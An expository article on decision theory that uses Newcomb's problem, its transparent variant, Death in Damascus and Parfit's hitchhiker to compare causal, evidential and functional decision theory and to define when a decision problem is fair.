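# Fair and unfair decision problems: when losing counts against a decision theory

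## Newcomb's problem and the complaint that it is unfair

A decision theory is a general rule for telling which choice is rational, given what an agent believes and wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality, because it leaves aside whether the wants are appropriate and the beliefs reasonable. Philosophers compare rival theories by working out what a follower of each would do in a decision problem, which specifies the options, the agent's information, and how the outcome depends on the agent and the world. If one theory's followers reliably end up poorer than another's, that seems to count against the theory. But some problems reward agents for how they think rather than what they choose, and losing in one of these may not be evidence against the theory. The dispute over which losses count developed largely around Newcomb's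 problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### Expected value

On the orthodox view, an agent who is unsure what will happen should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and money can stand in for it if every extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 30% and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 0.30 × $100 + 0.70 × $0 = $30. A person who held thousands of these tickets would average about $30 per ticket, so the ticket is a better choice than $25 in cash.

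In general, an agent evaluates an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent did the act, then adding up the results. With the ticket, everyone agrees that this probability is 30%. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret "if the agent did the act" when an act is evidence for something that it does not cause.

### The two boxes

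William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in a 1969 essay. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) credits that essay with introducing the puzzle to philosophers. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor (a being or program that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast) put the million in box B if it foresaw one-boxing and left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

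| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the version that Nozick wrote for *Scientific American*, which appears in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), the predictor has no exact accuracy, only a record that inspires "enormous confidence". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the accuracy at 99%, which allows a calculation:

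- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

These are the averages that a large crowd of one-boxers and a large crowd of two-boxers would take home. One-boxers would still average more if the predictor were much less accurate than 99%. If it is right with probability *p* about both kinds of chooser, one-boxers average *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000. One-boxers therefore do better whenever *p* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin flip. Many of the magazine's readers wrote in with that cutoff.

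The argument for two-boxing is based on the payoffs in each column of the table, not on the averages. If box B is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. The contents cannot change now, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 either way. Decision theorists say that it *dominates* one-boxing. Nozick pointed out that people who accept this argument fully expect to find box B empty and still think it right to take both boxes, so they are not trying to outwit the predictor.

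Neither side has persuaded the other. Of the first 148 readers whose letters Nozick read, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured two, and the rest proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two boxes. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### What three theories make of it

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects the agent expects to be best. When a follower of CDT compares her options, she varies only the act and its effects. Her choice can't affect the prediction, which has already been made, so she uses the same probability *q* that box B is full for both options. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, whatever the value of *q*, so she takes both boxes. The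 predictor will nearly always have predicted this and left box B empty, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. For a follower of EDT, learning that she had taken one box would make it 99% likely that the box was full, and learning that she had taken both would make it 99% likely that it was empty. So the two quantities she compares are exactly the $990,000 and the $11,000 above, and she takes one box. (This assumes that she is not already certain what she will do. If she gives one of the acts probability zero, there is no probability conditional on that act for her to consult.)

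Nozick used an example to show that choosing an action because it would be good news can be a mistake. A man does not know which of two men was his father. Only one of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son would be happier as an academic than as a baseball player, whether or not he dies young. But becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's choice of career cannot change who his father was. He then asked one-boxers to explain why Newcomb's problem is different, but warned that a clear case does not by itself settle an unclear one, because whatever makes the unclear case harder may also change the right answer.

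Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed, can be read as an answer to that challenge. An agent who follows FDT treats her decision as the output of a function, and chooses as if she were fixing that output wherever the function is computed, including in any prediction or copy of her decision process. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although no signal passes between them, because both are doing the same sum. Similarly, a good predictor contains a model that computes the same function as the agent's deliberation. When the follower of FDT imagines deciding on one box, she therefore imagines the forecast matching. She calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for one box against $11,000 for two, and takes one. A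 gene contains no such model, and neither does the lesion in a case much like Nozick's that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, where the lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. There the follower of FDT holds the probability of cancer fixed and smokes, as a follower of CDT would. They concede that they have no general method for working out which things depend on a function's output in this way, though in Newcomb's problem the description of the case specifies the dependence.

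So the followers of EDT and FDT both take one box, for different reasons, and the predictor treats them alike.

### Acts and policies

An act is what an agent does on one occasion. A policy specifies what the agent would do on each observation it might receive. In Newcomb's problem the agent sees the same two boxes whatever the forecast was, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act.

That changes if box B is transparent. In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the writer Gary Drescher, the predictor fills box B if it foresees that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent may see box B full or empty, and in either case can take one box or both, which makes four policies. Suppose that Ann would take only box B if it were full and both boxes if it were empty, and that Ben would take both boxes regardless. Suppose also that each of them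 finds box B empty. This is the usual result for Ben, but for Ann it is bad luck that happens about once in a hundred games. Each then takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Ann and Ben acted identically that day, but they had different policies. Over many games with a 99% accurate predictor, Ann averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while Ben averages $11,000. The predictor responds to what each of them would do in front of a full box, which Ben hardly ever sees, and not to what they do in front of an empty one. So the phrase "the payoff depends on what the agent does" is looser than it sounds, because a payoff can depend on a part of the policy that the agent seldom or never gets to carry out.

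### The complaint and the reply

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Two-boxers answer that the game is unfair to them. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because there was no million to be had when they chose, and that the riches were reserved for the irrational. In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer Chloe tells the one-boxer Erica that the comparison is unfair because "you had more money in front of you".

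Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to choices. How an agent arrives at one-boxing makes no difference, provided that it does so predictably. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", a silly rule that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. If the options are labelled "one-box" and "two-box", agents who follow this rule average $990,000, like everyone else who takes one box.

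By contrast, this game does discriminate between decision theories. An infallible mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT and nothing to anyone else. Players press one of two buttons, neither of which is connected to anything. If a follower of EDT and a follower of FDT both press the left button, only the follower of EDT gets the million. The follower of FDT would have got nothing by pressing the right button either.

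| Theory followed | Choice in Newcomb's problem | Average in Newcomb's problem | Payment from the mind reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | $11,000 | $0 |
| EDT | box B only | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| FDT | box B only | $990,000 | $0 |

The bottom two rows show the difference. In Newcomb's problem, two agents who make the same choice earn the same amount, whatever their reasons, but the mind reader may pay only one of two agents who choose alike. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that FDT loses in games like the mind reader's and that no theory is safe from them. They say the same of a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who *would* two-box if they ever faced Newcomb's problem. That case is a little harder to classify, because the payment depends on a choice rather than on the reasoning behind it. But the choice belongs to a different problem, and nothing the agent does in the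 present one affects the payment.

A two-boxer might still object that everyone who follows CDT takes both boxes, so a game that punishes two-boxers punishes followers of CDT, whatever the predictor intends. As it stands, this argument would make any problem with a better and a worse option unfair to theories that favour the worse one. Suppose an agent may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill, and some theory favours the $1 bill. Its followers will end up $99 worse off each time, but nobody would call that choice unfair.

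But the two-boxer has a better version of the complaint. The agent gets the $100 by picking up the bill, whereas the million was either in box B or not before the agent did anything. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the claim that agents have no say in which decision procedure they implement from the claim that they have no say in which action they output. A two-boxer can accept this distinction and agree that she has a say in her action, but deny that she has any say in a forecast somebody made yesterday. The main disagreement seems to be over whether a payoff that depends on an accurate forecast of a choice thereby depends on the choice.

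The answer may depend partly on how the predictor works. Lewis (1979) suggested that the ideal method is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament and see whether it takes the thousand. Such a predictor relies only on what the replica does. The predictor in Gallow's dialogue analyses brain scans, and it might well notice that Chloe follows CDT and infer that she will take both boxes. Unlike the mind reader, it uses her theory only as evidence about her act. If a follower of CDT were going to take one box by mistake, a good enough predictor would foresee this and fill the box. A predictor that withheld the million from Chloe just because she follows CDT would be treating her unfairly, as Yudkowsky and Soares agree. These two predictors differ only over agents who don't act as their theory recommends, so their payment records could look the same for a very long time.

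Chloe objects that she and Erica were playing from different positions, rather than that the predictor looked at the wrong thing. Erica accepts that this sort of objection can be good. In an earlier round with transparent boxes, another player, Fred, saw a million dollars in front of him, took it and left the $1,000 behind. He ended up richer than Erica, whose own box was visibly empty, yet both women think he chose badly. Erica says that she and Fred were not making the same choice, because that would require the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, and their evidence differed. By that standard, she and Chloe *were* making the same choice when they faced the opaque box. Chloe thinks the standard leaves out how much money was there to take, which can differ greatly between players even when a game responds only to their choices.

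Judging a loss therefore requires knowing what the payoff depended on, which could be the act, the policy, a forecast of either, or the theory itself. It also requires knowing in which respects the agents had to be comparable, and whether they were. These facts still don't settle what the loss shows. Lewis knew that one-boxers end up with the millions. He thought that two-boxers could consistently hold that this proves nothing, that one-boxers could consistently hold the opposite, and that the result was a standoff.

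## Defining a fair problem by what the payoff depends on

We can find out what a payoff depends on by writing down the rule that computes it, then substituting until the rule includes only chance and facts about the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent gets $1,000,000 if box B is full, plus $1,000 if she takes both boxes. This rule includes the contents of box B, so we replace them with the predictor's forecast, which determined them. We then replace the forecast with whatever the predictor based it on.

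*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) has a formula for that last step. Suppose that an agent takes only box B with probability *p*, and that the predictor can read this probability but not the outcome of any coin she tosses. The predictor's accuracy *α* runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). It forecasts one-boxing with probability (2*α* − 1)*p* + (1 − *α*). With the usual amounts in the boxes, the agent's expected payoff is therefore

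*V*(*p*) = $1,000,000 × [(2*α* − 1)*p* + (1 − *α*)] + $1,000 × (1 − *p*).

At 99% accuracy, the formula gives $990,000 for a certain one-boxer (*p* = 1) and $11,000 for a certain two-boxer (*p* = 0), the same averages as before. An agent who tosses a fair coin averages $500,500. The only fact about the agent in the formula is her policy, *p*. Her act alone would not determine her average payoff, because a coin-tosser who happens to take only box B finds it full half the time, while a certain one-boxer finds it full 99 times in 100.

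The same substitution works when a problem contains several predictors or copies of the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses "dependant" for any part of the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. If the agent's policy is π₀, then dependant *j* has the policy π*ⱼ* = *Fⱼ*(π₀), where *Fⱼ* is a function given in the problem description. A dependant whose function returns π₀ unchanged is in effect a copy of the agent. For Newcomb's predictor, the function is the forecasting formula above. After the substitution, π₀ is the only fact about the agent that remains, however many dependants there are.

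Other payment rules need more information about the agent. Here are five things that a payoff can depend on, roughly from the narrowest dependence to the widest:

- **The act.** The agent gets $10 for pressing the left button.
- **The policy.** She gets $10 if she would press left on seeing a red light, even if the light stays green.
- **The name of her theory.** She gets $10 if she follows EDT.
- **Her program text.** She gets $10 if her source code has an even number of characters.
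- **A trait outside the program.** She gets $10 if she has blue eyes.

Anyone who had the full program of an artificial agent could work out its policy and, in principle, the theory it follows. They couldn't work out the program from the policy, because many programs produce the same policy. The policy and the theory don't determine each other either. Followers of EDT and FDT can have the same policy in a given problem, and two followers of EDT can have different policies if their beliefs differ. Eye colour isn't in the program, so the last rule requires a description of the whole agent.

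### Decision-determined problems

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) starts from the purpose of the word "fair", calling a problem fair if he would count an agent's underperformance in it against her rationality. The underperformance must be systematic, rather than one unlucky loss, and the agent must expect it.

Those requirements are still too weak, as his chewing-gum example shows. A gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes its carriers like gum, though chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. A carrier who chews has an 89% chance of dying of an abscess, compared with 11% for a non-carrier who abstains. She does worse than the abstainer and knows that she will. But she would have had a 99% chance of dying if she had abstained, so chewing was a good choice. The gap between the two people comes mostly from the gene.

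Yudkowsky therefore adds a condition on the payoff. He calls a problem *decision-determined*, or "algorithm-invariant", if agents who make the same decision always get the same payoff, whichever algorithm produced the decision. Most problems in the literature have this property because an ordinary payoff table has a row for each decision. If a table instead had a row for each theory, and gave some theorists $1,000,000 and others $1,000, nobody would accept it as evidence about which theory is rational.

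A payoff can depend on more than the decision even if everyone who made the same decision has received the same payoff. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month, so the length of the illness seems to depend only on the choice. But it also depends on genotype. Vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people of one genotype ill for a month and people of the other ill for a day. By coincidence, only people of the first genotype have ever taken B.

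For this reason his stricter definition applies to the mechanism, meaning the whole procedure that computes the payoff. At each step the mechanism may refer to only one property of the agent, her *decision-type*, which is "what sort of choice the agent makes on decision D". D must be a decision she faces in the past or future of the problem. The mechanism may also use chance. If a predictor fills the box for only 90% of one-boxers, people who chose alike receive different amounts, but the problem is still decision-determined because every one-boxer had the same 90% chance.

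The mechanism of Newcomb's problem uses the agent's decision-type twice, once when the predictor fills the box and once when the agent chooses. Yudkowsky contrasts this with *action-determined* problems, whose mechanisms refer only to acts the agent has already performed. He argues that no agent can systematically beat a follower of CDT on these problems, and he suggests that they are the ones a causal decision theorist would accept as fair. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since a reference to an act can be rewritten as a reference to the kind of choice the agent makes, but Newcomb's problem is decision-determined without being action-determined.

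### The swap test

In the wiki entry *Fair problem class*, which Yudkowsky last edited in January 2017, a problem is fair if the payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, "not directly on their algorithm". The word "directly" is necessary because an algorithm always affects the payoff indirectly, by producing the choices.

This idea can be turned into a test. Take an agent, replace her with another who has the same policy but differs in any other way you like, and see whether the payoff changes. Write π(*A*) for the policy of agent *A* and *V*(*A*) for her payoff, or for her chances of each possible payoff if luck is involved. The problem passes if, for all possible agents *A* and *B*,

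π(*A*) = π(*B*) implies *V*(*A*) = *V*(*B*).

This is the same as requiring that some function *g* satisfy *V*(*A*) = *g*(π(*A*)) for every agent. If such a function exists, equal policies earn equal payoffs. Conversely, if equal policies always earn equal payoffs, we can define *g* of a policy as the payoff that agents with that policy receive. A problem that meets this condition is *extensional*, the term logicians use when only a rule's outputs matter and not how it is written.

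The test covers all possible agents, including any who have never played, so the vaccine problem fails it. It covers differences in agents' bodies as well as in their programs. Some problems that treat agents differently before they choose also fail. Suppose the experimenter shows a green light to agents with short programs and a red light to agents with long ones, and the two colours lead to different payoffs. This problem fails because two agents with the same policy can earn different amounts.

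The standard example of a problem that fails involves an alphabetizer, an agent who follows alphabetical decision theory. In *Fair problem class*, an experimenter offers options X and Y and pays $10 to an agent who chooses X because it comes first alphabetically. An agent who chooses X for any other reason, such as wanting money, gets nothing. Let *A* be the alphabetizer and *B* an agent who chooses X hoping to get the $10. They see the same thing and choose the same option, so their policies are equal, but *A* gets $10 and *B* gets $0. If the experimenter instead paid $10 to anyone who chose X, whatever their reason, both would get $10 and the problem would pass.

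In Yudkowsky's harsher version, box A holds $1,000, box B holds $2,000, and a superintelligence will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses by alphabetical order. An ordinary parent who took box A to save the child would fail, because the superintelligence monitors thoughts and would see that the parent had chosen by weighing consequences. An artificial agent that could edit its own code might save the child by giving itself a rule to choose alphabetically just this once. Yudkowsky thinks the agent would be right to do so, but he doesn't think this shows any defect in its original rule of weighing consequences.

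Alphabetizers can also do well in an extensional problem, as they do in Newcomb's problem, but so can anyone else who chooses the same option. The test probably matters mainly because anyone with the winner's policy gets the winner's payoff in such a problem, so a loser cannot blame anything about herself except her policy.

Whether a problem passes the test can depend on what counts as a policy. Nozick specified in a footnote to his 1969 essay that the predictor leaves box B empty if it foresees that the agent will decide by flipping a coin. Yudkowsky concludes that the original problem is not decision-determined, since an agent who takes only box B because of a coin does worse than one who takes it after reasoning. But if a policy includes probabilities, as in the formula above, the coin-flipper (*p* = 0.5) and the reasoner (*p* = 1) have different policies, so their different payoffs no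 longer make the problem fail the test. The problem would still fail if the agent used a two-headed coin, because that agent has *p* = 1, like the reasoner, but finds box B empty.

### The dilemma at hand

Yudkowsky and Soares informally define a fair problem as one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They leave open whether anyone can make this definition precise.

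The phrase about the dilemma at hand excludes punishment for what the agent would do in other problems. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples is a game that punishes everyone who takes $100 in a different problem, where CDT recommends taking it. Agents who follow CDT do badly in this game, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this is evidence against CDT. Nothing the agent does in the game makes a difference, as with the mind reader who rewards would-be two-boxers. Someone could also invent a penalty like this for any choice in any problem, including the best choice.

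Without the restriction, such a game could pass the swap test, because the penalty depends on a choice and a policy could in principle cover every problem an agent might ever meet. The philosopher Christopher Meacham's "comprehensive strategy" is a policy of this kind, which assigns one of the available acts to every decision problem. Two agents with the same comprehensive strategy would receive the same penalty. The game fails the test only if it compares policies for the present problem alone, because two agents can then behave identically in that problem and still receive different treatment.

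Whether a problem seems fair can depend on where it begins and ends. Suppose an agent can pick up a $100 bill in the morning, and in the afternoon an official fines everyone who picked it up $500. If the afternoon is treated as a separate problem, the fine looks like punishment for conduct in another problem. But the morning and afternoon can also be treated as one problem, in which picking up the bill leads to a net loss of $400 and an agent who knows the rule will leave it alone. The 2010 definition allows for this by including decisions in the problem's past and future. A fine is objectionable when it depends on what the agent *would* have done with a bill that nobody ever offers her.

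In a harder, intermediate case, the payoff depends on how the agent would respond to an observation that belongs to the problem but never occurs. The 2010 definition seems to exclude this case, because Yudkowsky limits the mechanism to decisions that the agent "does definitely face". The wiki entry allows it by mentioning policies. Yudkowsky and Soares don't address the point directly, but they support their claim about fair problems with a story about a blackmailer who makes her threat only if she foresees that the victim would pay. An agent that follows FDT would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never threatens it. The agent is protected by a refusal it never has to carry out, so the story counts as a fair problem only if "behaviour" includes that refusal.

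### Why beliefs have to be accurate

A sensible agent with the wrong information can still do badly on a problem that passes the swap test. In an example from Yudkowsky, Randy, who follows CDT, can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000. The orange button also cancels a deposit of $1,000,000 that he would otherwise receive on Wednesday. If he doesn't know this, he presses orange and ends up with $10,000 instead of $1,001,000. The payoff depends only on which button he presses, so the problem is extensional and even action-determined. But his loss of $991,000 isn't evidence against CDT, since any theory on which he should prefer more money would also have led him to press orange.

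Suppose Randy knows about the deposit but leaves it out of his reasoning. He can no longer blame his loss on missing information. Yudkowsky thinks followers of CDT treat the forecast in Newcomb's problem the same way. They know that the sort of choice they make influenced it, but they don't let this knowledge affect their choice. A two-boxer would answer that the orange button cancels the deposit, whereas taking both boxes removes nothing from box B. But neither side can blame her loss on false beliefs, since she expects the box to be empty.

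Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares testing a decision theory to testing a medicine. It would be absurd to demand that a flu treatment cure patients who wrongly believe they have the flu, or that a decision theory do well for agents with false beliefs. Greene therefore evaluates theories in an "experimental resolution" of each problem, an imagined set-up in which the agent's degrees of belief match the objective chances. The agent doesn't have to be certain of anything, but if she is 99% confident in a predictor's forecast, the predictor has to be right about 99% of the time.

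The resolution also fills a gap in the argument from riches. Nozick wrote only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, and Greene points out that nobody can calculate actual earnings from that. The predictor might be a fraud. The claim that one-boxers end up richer follows only once we stipulate that the agent's confidence is justified.

Greene also assumes unlimited capacity for thought when evaluating ideal rationality. Otherwise, a theory might lose only because its followers ran out of time to calculate.

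### Greene's condition and the blue-eyed prize

Greene's condition on payoffs, *theory-extensionality*, requires that the conditions for reward and punishment "do not essentially reference the decision-making theory that the agent employs". A problem that violates it, such as one in which a demon kills everyone who uses CDT, is *theory-intensional*. Greene says counting those deaths against CDT would be like rejecting a flu treatment because a placebo did better in a trial where someone poisoned everyone who got the treatment.

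Because of the word "essentially", a problem can still count as fair when the predictor uses an agent's theory only as evidence about her choice, as the one with the brain scans might. The rule for filling the box still mentions only the predicted choice, whereas the demon's rule cannot be described without mentioning the agent's theory.

Greene's condition, theory-extensionality, is much weaker than passing the swap test. Suppose a problem pays $10 for having blue eyes. The rule mentions no decision theory, so the problem is theory-extensional. But it fails the swap test, because replacing a blue-eyed agent with a brown-eyed one that has the same policy lowers the payoff from $10 to nothing. In an earlier essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky likewise set aside a being who rewards people born with a particular gene and one who rewards a particular algorithm.

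The table applies the four definitions to some simple payment rules. It covers only what each definition requires of the payoff, and assumes that the agent's beliefs are accurate.

| The agent gets $10 for | Decision-determined | Depends only on choices and policies | Depends only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand | Theory-extensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pressing the left button | yes | yes | yes | yes |
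| an accurate forecast that she will press left | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| being disposed to press left on a red light that never comes on | apparently not | yes | apparently | yes |
| being disposed to press left in a game she never plays | no | depends on the scope of "policies" | no | yes |
| having blue eyes | no | no | no | yes |
| choosing left because it comes first in the alphabet | no | no | no | no |
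| following EDT | no | no | no | no |

The blue-eyed prize isn't really a counterexample to Greene, whose comparisons are meant to hold everything constant except the theory. If CDT and EDT followers in the experiment have blue eyes equally often, the prize adds the same amount to both groups' average earnings. It would distort the comparison only if the groups differed in eye colour, as naturally occurring groups might. Theory-extensionality is therefore a usable standard for a controlled comparison, but someone who has only the record of who won and who lost also needs the stricter test.

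Such records will rarely come from problems that cleanly pass the swap test. People try to predict one another from faces and voices, and some honest people blush more readily than others. Yudkowsky describes situations like this as "decision-contaminated", meaning that the payoff depends partly on what the agent will do and partly on other things about her. Two people with the same policy may be treated differently, so the situation fails the test. A loss could still be due largely to the policy. To find out how much, one would have to compare people who blush equally easily but would choose differently.

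## Testing the standard decision problems for fairness

We now apply the swap test to the problems that decision theorists argue about most. For each one, we write down the payoff rule, check whether it depends on anything about the agent besides her policy, and see which theory's followers end up poorer.

Newcomb's problem has already passed. If the predictor never makes mistakes, its payoff formula shortens to

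*V*(*p*) = $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the agent takes only box B. Followers of CDT (*p* = 0) get $1,000, and followers of EDT and FDT (*p* = 1) get $1,000,000.

Newcomb's problem passes the fairness test because of how the predictor works, not because the predictor is accurate. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, describes a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. This predictor is as accurate about blue-eyed people as the usual one. But if a blue-eyed agent and a brown-eyed agent both take one box, the blue-eyed agent finds it empty and the brown-eyed agent finds it full, so this version fails the test. A blue-eyed follower of FDT would take both boxes here, because the forecast doesn't depend on anything she computes.

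### Problems that turn on a single act

In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, the agent and someone who reasons exactly as she does sit in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs for the agent:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

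The amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of box B. The agent gets $1,000,000 if her twin cooperates, plus $1,000 if she herself defects. If each cooperates with probability *p*, the formula above gives her average payoff. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

The twin prisoner's dilemma passes the swap test if the other player is always a twin of whoever is playing. If we replaced the agent but kept her old twin, the new agent would face an ordinary opponent, and problems built around a fixed copy of one agent raise a separate difficulty. Followers of CDT defect, since defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, and they get $1,000 each. Followers of EDT and FDT cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

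Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978, has a less friendly predictor. Death forecasts perfectly where people will be and waits for them there. An agent in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, but she survives only if she and Death are in different cities. Since they never are, the payoffs are

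*V*(stay) = $0 and *V*(flee) = −$1,000.

These depend only on where she goes, so the problem passes. (This takes the warning as given. If Death chose whom to warn by foreseeing how they would react, the payoff would depend on a policy.)

Followers of EDT and FDT stay and save the $1,000. A follower of CDT has trouble deciding, because she treats Death's location as fixed. If she expects to stay, she expects Death in Damascus and would rather be in Aleppo, but once she expects to flee, she would rather be in Damascus. The philosopher James Joyce proposed that she should keep revising her expectations until the two options look equally good. If she expects to stay with probability *q*, she also believes with probability *q* that Death is in Damascus. She then values staying at (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 and fleeing at *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which are equal when *q* is 0.5005. If she acts with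 those probabilities, she flees 49.95% of the time and wastes about $500 on average.

Even this loss exists only because fleeing has a price. Greene observes that if the two cities were equally pleasant and fleeing were free, everyone would die with the same payoff, and the result would favour no theory.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed raised the stakes of the choice by adding a coin toss that Death cannot predict. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, fleeing is free, survival is worth $1,000, and the coin costs $1. Agents who buy the coin and use it to pick their city survive half the time and average $499. The others all die. But a follower of CDT who treats Death's location as fixed always values going to at least one of the cities at $500 or more, so she won't pay for the coin.

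Whether she does worse depends on what else Death can foresee. An agent who can't settle on a city has to break the tie somehow, and Ahmed's comparison assumes that Death can foresee how she does this but not how the coin falls. The blog post *Dicing with death*, a reply to Ahmed's paper of the same name, considers the alternatives. If Death can foresee the coin but not the tie-break, undecided followers of CDT survive half the time, while followers of EDT may pick a city and die. If he can foresee neither, both groups survive half the time, but followers of EDT may have paid for the coin. The post also argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision in Ahmed's version. An undecided agent knows she is doomed, so any firm choice looks better to her, but once she has made one, some alternative looks better. In that case CDT recommends nothing, which the post calls "a little awkward".

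All of these versions pass the swap test if Death has the same powers over everyone. If he could foresee one agent's tie-breaks but not another's, two agents with the same odds of going to each city would have different chances of surviving, and the problem would fail the test.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* also has a version of the problem in which CDT gives a definite answer. The agent can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on the mountain, she gets to talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501. She values surviving anywhere at $1,000.

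| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

For any fixed location of Death, going to either city pays more than climbing Olympus, so followers of CDT go to one of the cities. But Death is always where the agent is, so climbers get $500 and everyone else gets nothing. The problem is as extensional as Newcomb's, and indecision doesn't explain why CDT's followers lose.

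### Problems that turn on a whole policy

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to what the agent would do in front of a full box B. With 99% accuracy, the four policies have these averages (Ann had the first policy and Ben the third):

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| take only B | take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
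| take only B | take only B | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| take both | take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| take both | take only B | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

The problem passes the swap test because the payoff depends only on which row the agent is in. It would fail if we compared acts alone, since agents in the second and fourth rows both take only box B, but those in the second row usually get $1,000,000 and those in the fourth usually get nothing.

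Followers of CDT and EDT are in the third row. Once a follower of EDT can see the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that it is missing, so she takes both. Her average payoff falls from $990,000 with an opaque box to $11,000 with a transparent one, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay to be blindfolded. A follower of FDT is in the first row. She reasons that the predictor has also computed her response to a full box, so she leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million.

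The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of FDT, accepts that nearly all one-boxers get a million dollars and most two-boxers get $1,000. He still thinks taking both boxes is rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. He and FDT's defenders agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether they show which choice is rational.

Parfit's hitchhiker is much the same problem in a different setting. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival, but can't enforce payment once they get there. The driver judges this correctly 99% of the time, and being left to die costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Her average payoffs are

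- *V*(pay on arrival) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- *V*(don't pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

The gap is $979,010, the same as between the first and third rows of the table. Followers of CDT and EDT wouldn't pay once they were safely in the city, so the driver usually leaves them behind. Followers of FDT would pay, so they usually get the ride. Yudkowsky and Soares think people who would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes are reacting to how the stories are told, perhaps because cheating a rescuer seems immoral.

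The driver's method matters here too. In the original story she detects lies, which isn't quite the same as predicting payment. Suppose two hitchhikers both promise to pay and neither would, but one of them sincerely believes that she will. A lie detector would let the sincere one into the car and leave the other in the desert. They have the same policy and different payoffs, so this version fails the swap test. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by assuming that the agents know what they would do, and elsewhere they describe the driver simply as predicting payment. (The toxin puzzle, which offers a prize for intending to drink a poison rather than for drinking it, depends on a similar distinction.)

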